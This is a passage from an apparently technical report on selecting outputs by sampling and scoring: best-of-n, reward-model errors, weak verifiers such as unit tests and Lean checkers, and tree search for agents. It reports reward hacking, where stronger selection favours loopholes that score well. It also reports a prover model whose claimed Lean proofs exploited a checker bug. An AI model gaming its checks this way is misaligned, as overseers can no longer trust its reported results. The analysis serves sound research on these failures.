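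Suppose ε is 0.001 and C is about 1. At n = 100, each term is about 0.01. At n = 10,000 the error term is 0.1, and at n = 1,000,000 it is as large as the entire scale. Huang and colleagues prove that for any n there are cases where the shortfall is about this large. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can't guarantee a shortfall smaller than roughly ε to the power 2/3, which is 0.01 here. A different selection method, discussed under the limits on selection, can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε itself.

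These are worst cases, in which the scorer's errors fall on exactly the answers that selection will pick. The theoretical results for best-of-n are better when no single answer needs a huge boost in probability, which tends to be true of tasks with only right and wrong answers, like those in the experiments. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers to each question, then simulated best-of-n with n = 8,192 by resampling from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K, on maths and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set, and on the harder MATH problems.

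| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The weakest reward model made GSM8K results clearly worse than no selection, so by the test above its errors must have favoured wrong answers. Its losses and gains on the other two tasks are close to the margin of error. The three larger models still improved accuracy over no selection with more than 8,000 draws, although we can't tell from one value of n whether accuracy was higher with fewer draws. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one by a wide margin on MATH, so a larger model isn't always better.

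### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as when stronger selection keeps raising the proxy score and the KL divergence, but true quality falls past some threshold. They distinguish four ways true quality can change as n increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

In their analysis, which shape appears depends on how true quality changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking. Reward hacking occurs when quality improves as outputs move up from the very bottom but gets worse as they approach the very top. When n is large, the condition at the top matters more, because outputs from the bottom are almost never selected.

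They also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality. That is too strong, and the delivery plans can provide a counterexample. Suppose plans in the bottom half of the simulator's ranking are poor and plans between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good. Plans above the 99th percentile leave out the distant customers, except for the top 0.01%, which serve everyone and cost even less. Best-of-7 then returns an acceptable plan 92% of the time, best-of-500 only about 6% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always, so the curve rises, falls and rises again, with two turning points.

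The theorem holds if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy's ranking goes up. That may be a fair description of an average over many prompts, but it is a less safe assumption for any single prompt. In the riddle example, the gold score of the selected answer rose, fell, then rose again as n grew.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested small proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score rose to a clear peak and then fell as selection increased. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all.

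### Newer reward models

Yu and colleagues still found a decline in the 512-draw experiments mentioned earlier, which mainly used the OASST reward model that did badly in the table. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 draws. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside maths.

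OASST dates from 2023, but Yu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on GSM8K with two small, newer reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. In one of their examples, OASST ranked a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, even though the solution reached the wrong answer and was not in the required format. For another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct and properly formatted solution 976th.

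*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models for selecting among up to 405 answers from small Gemma models. It finds that the proxy score rose most with the standard kind of reward model, but that model's picks scored lowest of the three on a separate gold model. The gap between proxy score and quality widened, which can happen without any fall in quality.

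The closest thing to a rerun of the 2022 experiment is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They were after the rule for training data that the OpenAI team couldn't find. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

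√( min(ln M, K) )

The formula from Aouad and colleagues fits their measurements closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. They reason that M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a finer choice than picking the best of 2M. Ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 to ln M, and for best-of-n an extra 2.3 nats corresponds to about ten times as many draws. The number of draws worth making therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula describes gains that level off once the data can't support a finer choice. Aouad and colleagues treat a decline beyond that point as a risk, but the formula doesn't predict its size.

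Larger reward models also help when developers use them to train a model rather than to select outputs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their judgement as text, and finds that their size is a major factor in true quality after training, even when the reward model is bigger than the model it trains. Accuracy on familiar test comparisons did not by itself predict which reward models would work well, and some half-trained ones worked better than the finished versions.

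Tests with few draws give more encouraging results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' scores on its benchmark and their performance when used for best-of-16 selection. That offers some reassurance to a developer who plans to draw 16 answers, but it is much weaker evidence about 10,000 draws, where a few badly overrated answers can decide the result.

The published peaks and declines mostly involve small reward models. In the experiments by Huang, Khalaf, Yu, Aouad and their colleagues, none of the reward models used for selection had more than 7 billion parameters. Better reward models clearly postpone the decline, and with the best ones it may come too late to matter in ordinary use. But the lack of a decline at 8,192 draws is poor evidence that none would appear at a million, because a small change in how the reward model scores its highest-ranked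 mistakes can move the turning point by a factor of a thousand.

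## Do checks on actual outcomes remove the problem?

A reward model can overrate an answer because of its length or tone. An outcome verifier runs the program, checks the proof or simulates the delivery round, so the answer's tone doesn't affect the result. This removes many of the errors that caused the falling curves in the reward-model experiments. But a verifier can still pass a wrong answer or test for the wrong thing.

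If a check never passes a wrong answer, more sampling can only help. Software can sample answers until one passes, and that answer will be right. If the check also rejects some right answers, the search takes longer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call a check that never passes a wrong answer an oracle verifier, and their standard example is a proof checker.

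### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and axioms. The theorem is just as true if the accepted proof is ugly or ten thousand lines long, or if a model produced it only on the millionth attempt.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to grade AI systems on problems with no known answer. They chose 68 problems from a collection that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open as of August 2026, and gave each of five AI systems a budget of up to $300 per problem to prove or disprove a Lean statement. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. A submission counts only if a separate program, Comparator, confirms that it proves exactly the required statement,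 uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes when Lean's kernel rechecks it from scratch. A system therefore gains nothing by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or by adding the conjecture as an axiom.

Two other benchmarks of open problems rely on numerical checks, often with a hand-written program for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these checks can both accept wrong answers and miss correct ones. A formula can match the reference value to many decimal places and still be unproven, and in July 2026 one of the benchmarks dropped two problems because their checkers would have missed correct solutions.

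Proof checkers can have bugs. On 28 July 2026, the Lean developers released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, true or false, even with Comparator in place (Lean, 2026). According to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to exploit the bug. The result was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report.

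An older bug, outside the kernel, let one of Lean's proof-writing commands report success when the kernel had not accepted a finished proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. That model was trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, so selection during training may already have favoured outputs that exploited the bug.

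Such bugs are rare, and developers fix them quickly. But if a statement is false, only an exploit can pass the check, so a long search will return either an exploit or nothing, however unlikely the model was to write an exploit in a single draw.

### Proving the wrong statement

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel checks the proof, but someone still has to check the statement being proved. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is error-prone. For example, Lean defines 2 minus 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 as 0, so a statement can look right to a mathematician but mean something else.

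Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements with many duplicates. The checks produced a machine-verified certificate of a serious defect in 398 cases, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Half of these cases came from one collection, whose files contained axioms or placeholders that a model could cite instead of proving anything.

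Faulty statements can make a model look worse or better than it is. Two proof-writing models solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other statements raised scores because they left out part of the original problem and were therefore easier to prove.

Erdős problem 124 shows how an easier statement can mislead people outside a benchmark. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof within hours, but of a weaker claim than Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute this to a faulty translation into Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős himself left out a key condition and that nobody had noticed the problem then followed from a known result.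 If Tao is right, a perfect translation would have led to the same easy proof.

More sampling makes this kind of mistake more likely to matter. If the statement as written is easy to prove and the intended one is hard, the search will find the easy proof first. The wholesaler's simulator, which ignores missed deliveries, has the same flaw.

### Code that passes weak tests

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if it gives the expected results on those inputs.

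Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise. They used these tests as the check. To measure true quality, they used extended versions of the two sets, to which other researchers had added many more tests. Their models ranged from small code generators such as CodeGen to GPT-4o, and each sample was a single answer with no agent loop. They drew at least 200 samples for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise.

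One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen wrote a program that also cut off the digits after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program, meant to sort a list of number words, silently dropped any word that appeared twice. Wrong programs that passed also complied less well with instructions about naming and comments.

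Among the programs that passed, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones, which limits how much sampling can improve their results. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right. Even with unlimited attempts, the weak model returns a program that has an 80% chance of being right, so it can't catch up by sampling. Several of the models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

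Most of the gap came from exercises with poor tests, but poor tests were common. In 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

Checking the final answer to a maths problem has a similar weakness if the reasoning matters. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that reached the right answer. Some got there through invalid steps, or through two mistakes that cancelled out. This happened with both general chat models and specialised maths models, and it persisted under best-of-n and tree search. GPT-4o was not good at spotting the flawed solutions. These solutions are fine for someone who only needs the number, but they are false positives for someone who plans to reuse the method or train another model on it.

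### A ceiling on success

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of false positives. Let a be the chance that a single sample is right and passes the check, and s the chance that it passes at all. The software draws n samples, picks at random among those that pass, and returns nothing if none do. The chance that at least one sample passes is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any sample that passes is right with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the chance of returning a right answer:

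S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right and passes, a, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that an answer passes, whether right or wrong, s, is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The success rate never exceeds a/s, which is about 67%.

| n | Some sample is right | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
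|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A check that passes only 5% of wrong answers can still let many through if the model produces nine wrong answers for every right one. With the same check, accuracy can reach at most 95% on a problem that the model gets right half the time, and at most 15% on one that it gets right 1% of the time. The check is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most want extra samples.

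A developer could easily miss the ceiling in small trials. If the check passed no wrong answers, success would be 38% instead of 34% at n = 5, but almost 100% instead of 67% at n = 100.

The first row also shows that a check can lower the success rate when there is only one sample, in this case from 10% to 9%. Iyengar found a much larger drop with an AI judge of code patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With a single attempt per issue, requiring the judge's approval cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good patches and the agent could not try again.

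The formula applies to one problem at a time. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, an instruction-following Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten samples would have included a right answer for 96% of them. They included one for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With many more samples, 98% of the problems had at least one right answer, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one for only about 43%.

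Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Strong models write fewer wrong programs, but those programs tend to be nearly right. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and all right programs passed, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. A developer who switches to a new model needs to measure the check's errors again, because a test suite that caught nearly all of the old model's mistakes may miss a third of the new one's.

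### When success falls instead of levelling off

The success rate in the formula levels off because the software treats all passing answers alike. Once an answer has passed, more samples don't change the odds that it is right.

Success can fall if the scorer also ranks the answers that pass. Suppose the software returns the fastest program that passes the tests. Correct programs may take similar amounts of time, while a program that skips a step the tests don't cover can be faster than any of them. Even if such programs are rare, success will fall towards zero as n grows, for the same reason that large batches kept returning the wholesaler's rare loophole.

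Iyengar proves the general version. When software returns the top-scoring answer, its success rate approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range, which can be above or below the average a/s. Both happen in practice. Weaver scores answers by combining many judges and reward models. Among answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the one Weaver scored highest was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that AI judges had approved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for relying on a single judge's approval.

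More sampling can also do harm overall if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In the worked example, the system returns two right answers for every wrong one, whatever n is. If a wrong answer does less harm than two right ones do good, more samples always help, and if it does more harm, it is best not to use the system at all. An intermediate number of samples can be best only when problems differ in difficulty.

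Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard programming exercises, using figures from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HumanEval. Easy exercises make up 58% of the total. Llama's programs are correct in 87% of attempts on the easy exercises and 13% on the hard ones. Every correct program passes the tests, as do a quarter of the incorrect ones. The system stops at the first program that passes.

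With these numbers, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. The model solves most easy exercises straight away, so nearly all the exercises left after two failures are hard ones, where most passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice as large, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times as large, the system shouldn't try at all. If wrong programs do no harm, the system should keep going, since the share of exercises it gets right rises from 56% to 72%.

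The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues had similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With further attempts, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and they could not explain why. The models are old and the exercises easy by current standards, so the exact limits may not carry over. But the same reasoning applies to any weak check on a mix of easy and hard problems. Developers can therefore use the number of attempts as a simple warning sign, because an answer that passed on the fiftieth attempt deserves less trust than one that passed on the first.

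### Judges with the same blind spots

Where no test exists, developers often ask a language model to judge whether an answer is right. This is a weaker check because the model reads the answer without observing a result. Developers can also ask several judges and go with the majority, which works well if the judges make different mistakes.

Iyengar tested this with published verdicts from eight AI judges on the Llama model's answers. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The average judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more. Many wrong answers are evidently plausible enough that most models accept them.

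A majority vote then makes the shared mistakes more likely. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. Extra votes lower the ceiling a/s whenever they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, although the average ceiling barely changed.

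On GPQA, the extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 samples per question, the system answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly. A panel of judges can therefore be worth using, but only a trial on problems with known answers can show whether it is.

### A robot that chooses actions by simulating them

Checks are harder to build for physical tasks than for code. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour and found that faster, less resource-intensive methods tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task. Rule-based and formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only if the written criteria, the estimated object positions and the assumed physics all match the real task.

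Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, introduced errors in object positions and physics to see how they affected selection. The researchers used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Such models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, so π0.5 is closer to a plain predictor than most current chat models. The researchers used a version that others had fine-tuned for LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated household tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of obstacles and human hands.

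The model stayed fixed throughout. At each decision it proposed between 1 and 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each proposal five control steps ahead and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and task progress. The robot carried out the top-scoring proposal for five steps, then the process repeated. This is best-of-n inside an agent loop, and the whole system is an outcome optimiser.

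The errors affected only the scoring. In one condition, the simulator's predictions of object positions were off by random amounts, typically around 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always acted in an accurate copy of the simulation, so the researchers could rescore each chosen action correctly. They ran 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty) ten times each.

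Selection helped a little on average, even with a faulty simulator. Across the three kinds of error, going from 1 proposal to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same increase brought these shares to 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty simulators achieved about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

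Some tasks went much worse with more proposals. When the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task where the simulated arm was too weak, violations rose from 40% with 5 proposals to 80% with 50, although the robot finished the task every time.

Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these striking cases after seeing the results. The banana figures come from ten runs at each setting, so the rise is from four violations to eight. The first example uses 50 runs per setting, and safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, when the researchers looked at 18 runs per task instead of ten. But the predicted score in that example also fell between 30 and 75 proposals, so it doesn't fit the usual pattern of a rising proxy score and falling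 quality. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions fits better. Between 30 and 75 proposals, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score fell from 0.023 to 0.022 and safe completion fell from 16 of 50 runs to 10.

The researchers also counted how often the robot chose an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe. For the noisy-position condition, they took decisions with 75 saved proposals each and looked at the first 5 proposals, the first 10 and so on. Each time, they discarded every proposal with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. A stricter filter can't remove these cases, because it would rely on the same wrong predictions.

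Part of this rise may come from how the researchers counted. With 5 proposals, the rule found nothing that looked safe at 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 proposals, it always found something. If a quarter of the 268 became unsafe choices with more proposals, that would explain the whole increase. The other two conditions give cleaner evidence because the number of decisions counted hardly varied. Unsafe choices that looked safe rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

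Khattar and colleagues then tried a softer rule that picks a proposal at random but favours those with higher scores. The table shows the results with 75 proposals as percentages of runs.

| Simulator used for scoring | Safe completion, top score | Violations, top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8 | 4.5 | – | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5 | 9.8 | 45.8 | 8.2 |
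| Arm too weak | 48.7 | 7.8 | 53.0 | 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 | 9.5 | 52.2 | 7.2 |

The gains are modest, and the best degree of softness was different for each kind of error. The researchers found the table's favourable setting for each error on the same 60 cases, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do slightly worse. Changing the weights on safety and progress was less dependable. It helped a little when the simulated arm was too strong but made both measures worse when the arm was too weak.

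The robot finished safely slightly more often with the softer rule and an arm that was too weak than with the accurate simulator and the top score. Chance could explain a difference that small. But the difference could also be real, because even the accurate simulator covered only the next five steps, and the action that scores best over five steps may leave the robot badly placed for the rest of the task.

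## What changes when selection is repeated inside a tree or evolutionary search?

The robot in the last experiment picked its best proposal every five steps, but it never compared two routes to the same goal or reversed a choice. A tree search does both by keeping several unfinished answers, scoring them, extending the promising ones, and returning to an earlier branch if a later one goes badly. Each round of selection starts from the partial answers chosen in the previous round, so a few hundred proposals can take the output much further from the model's ordinary behaviour than choosing among a few hundred complete answers could.

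### One cycle of tree search

In the puzzle Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of GPT-4 solve such puzzles one equation at a time. One prompt asked for possible next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another asked the same model to rate the chance that the remaining numbers could still reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The software collected three ratings for each candidate, kept the five best candidates and moved on to the next equation.

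On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in one go and 74% with the search. The search solved 45% when it kept only one candidate per step. About 60% of the attempts without search could no longer reach a solution after the first equation, which explains why early selection helped so much. With 100 separate attempts per puzzle, and credit if any of them was right, GPT-4 still solved only 49% without the search.

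The ratings in that search are the model's own opinions of unfinished work. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, added feedback from outside the model. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used. For an agent that is shopping online for an item matching a description, one cycle goes like this:

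1. Starting from the first page, the software follows the most promising branch at each level until it reaches a page with no branches yet.
2. The model proposes several next actions, such as five different clicks or search phrases, and the website carries out each one.
3. The model rates each resulting page for progress. The software combines this rating with how often the model proposed the action.
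4. The search continues from the highest-rated page until the agent buys something, and the shopping site returns a score for the purchase.
5. The software passes that score back up the tree, updating the average for every page on the route.
6. If the purchase was wrong, the model writes a note about its mistakes, and later attempts include the note in the prompt.

"Most promising" in the first step doesn't simply mean the highest average. The software picks the branch with the largest value of

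average score + w × √( ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this branch )

where w sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Take w = 1 and a page visited ten times. A branch with an average of 0.6 after eight visits gets 1.14, and one with an average of 0.4 after two visits gets 1.47, so the search tries the second branch next. If that attempt scores 1, the branch's average rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

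With this search, GPT-3.5 bought exactly the right item for 38% of 50 shopping instructions, compared with 28% for a plain agent and 32% for the best of 30 separate runs, though these differences amount to only a few purchases. On the HumanEval programming exercises, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 92.7%, with model-written tests guiding the search. The largest gain was on questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, where GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 32% to 63%. But there the system received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which it would not have when answering a real user's question.

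### How repeated selection compounds

The effect of repetition is easiest to calculate without backtracking. Suppose an answer has 20 steps. At each step the model proposes 8 continuations, the software keeps the highest-scoring one, and the next step starts from there. The 160 proposals together contain about as much text as 8 complete answers.

One round of best-of-8 selection can make a continuation at most 8 times as likely. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a path that is selected at each of 20 steps can become up to 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times as likely. Choosing once from 160 complete outputs could make an output at most 160 times as likely. That limit doesn't apply to the search's 160 proposals because, from the second step on, the model is continuing text that selection has already chosen.

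KL divergences add up over the steps because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Without ties, each best-of-8 step contributes ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.20 nats, so 20 steps contribute about 24.1. One-shot best-of-n would need an n of about 79 billion to reach the same divergence, since ln n − 1 ≈ 24.1.

| Method | Text generated, in complete answers | Largest possible increase in a path's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
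|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete answers | 8 | 8 times | 1.2 |
| Best of 160 complete answers | 160 | 160 times | 4.1 |
| Best of 8 at each of 20 steps | 8 | 10¹⁸ times | 24.1 |
| Best of 79 billion complete answers | 79 billion | 79 billion times | 24.1 |

Repeated proposals and tied scores lower these figures, just as they do for one-shot selection. A large shift is useful only if each step's score tracks the final result.

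Suppose a proof needs the right choice at each of 20 steps, and the model makes the right choice half the time. A single attempt succeeds about once in a million. Drawing 160 complete proofs and checking them perfectly raises the chance of finding a correct one to 0.015%. Drawing 8 proposals at each step and keeping the best, with a scorer that always recognises the right choice, succeeds 92% of the time, because a step fails only if all 8 proposals are wrong. Matching that success rate by drawing complete proofs would take about 2.7 million.

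If the step scores carry no information, the search's chance of success falls back to one in a million. If the scorer is right at 19 steps but scores the wrong choice higher at one, the right choice is selected at that step only if all 8 proposals are right, so overall success drops from 92% to 0.4%. Picking at random at that step would have given 46%. A search that backtracks can recover from such a mistake if a later score exposes it.

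Because its effect compounds, repeated selection can also find loopholes that a single round of selection would almost always miss. Suppose the wholesaler's software edits the delivery plan one change at a time, and six particular edits together drop the three distant customers. The model proposes each edit 10% of the time, and the simulator rates each one as the cheapest option available. Without selection, the model produces this bad plan once in a million attempts. Selecting the best of 48 complete sequences returns it about once in 21,000. Selecting the best of 8 proposals at each step, for a total of 48 proposed edits, returns it 3.4% of the time. Step-by-step selection strongly favours loopholes like this one, where every step scores well. If one of the early edits looked expensive, the same search would usually discard it and never reach the bad plan.

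### Stronger search against a step scorer

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested search with a scorer built to track the final result. PaLM 2-S*, a Google base model, wrote solutions to competition maths problems after seeing a few examples, so it was close to a plain predictor. They trained the scorer by running the model repeatedly from each step of a solution and recording how often it reached the right answer. An earlier scorer, trained on people's ratings of GPT-4's steps, was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n.

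Beam search keeps the highest-scoring steps and samples several continuations from each. In a comparison with best-of-n, beam search was clearly better when there were few samples. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples per problem, and it often did worse than best-of-n.

Results differed greatly between problems, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n didn't. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n, and on the hardest level neither made much progress.

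Beam search found some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others that were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues think the scorer is mostly right on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its errors. On harder problems, the model rarely finds the right answer by itself, and the scorer's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

The study also tested lookahead search, which simulates up to three further steps before scoring each candidate step. It generally did worst for a given budget, even though simulating ahead should make the scores more accurate. It did worse partly because looking three steps ahead uses four times as many samples. Choosing the method and settings by problem difficulty worked much better than using the same ones for every problem, and at some budgets it nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter as many samples.

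*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) later looked more closely at scorer quality by running the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 reasoning questions. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, and the other was a scorer trained to rate individual steps. The experiments used three instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and considered up to 16 candidates per step.

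| Model | Accuracy without search | Change with confidence scores | Change with trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |
| Llama | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen | 71.7% | about 0 | +3.4 points |

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which one candidate is right, the rest are wrong, and every score includes random noise. If Δ is the gap in quality and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the largest useful number of candidates is about

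1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

A gap of 2.33 standard deviations allows 16 candidates, and a gap of 4 allows about 3,000.

The formula gives the point where the best wrong candidate typically scores as high as the right one, but it doesn't explain how search could do worse than no search. For that, the scoring errors must favour bad answers, as with the reward models. Confidence scores may have such errors because the model assigns high probability to fluent mistakes. The Llama loss could also be chance, since it is only about one and a half times its margin of statistical error. The gains with the trained scorer are more convincing, although 16 candidates per step is too few to tell whether they would reverse with more.

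### Searching over actions

A search over text can discard a bad branch without consequences, but trying a branch in a search over actions may change the world. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, searched over working copies of shopping, forum and other websites. At each turn, the software took the most promising page found so far, had GPT-4o judge 20 times whether the task was complete, on track or failing, and averaged the judgements into a score. GPT-4o then suggested actions, and the software carried out the five most frequent ones and added the resulting pages to the list of pages to explore. After at most 20 pages, the agent committed to the route with the highest score.

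The search raised GPT-4o's success from 18.9% to 26.4% on 910 tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on 812 mostly text-based ones. In a test on 200 tasks, success depended heavily on the scorer. It was 24.5% with no search, 28.5% with a single GPT-4o judgement per page, 37.0% with the average of 20 judgements, and 43.5% when the software used the benchmark's own check of whether the task was complete.

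The software returned to an earlier page by resetting the website and replaying every action that had led there. Nobody can reset a real shop after placing an order, so Koh and colleagues suggest blocking irreversible actions during the search, or training a model to predict what an action would do.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, took the second route. In their system, WebDreamer, GPT-4o describes what each candidate action would probably change on the page, then scores the imagined result. The system carries out only the highest-scoring action on the website. On 233 of the image-based tasks, a plain agent succeeded 17.6% of the time, WebDreamer 23.6% and a search over real pages 26.2%. WebDreamer was four to five times faster than the real search. On one set of 100 tasks on live websites, it raised success from 26% to 37%. Imagining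 one step ahead worked best. Longer simulations accumulated errors, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) gives as a reason for training smaller, specialised prediction models.

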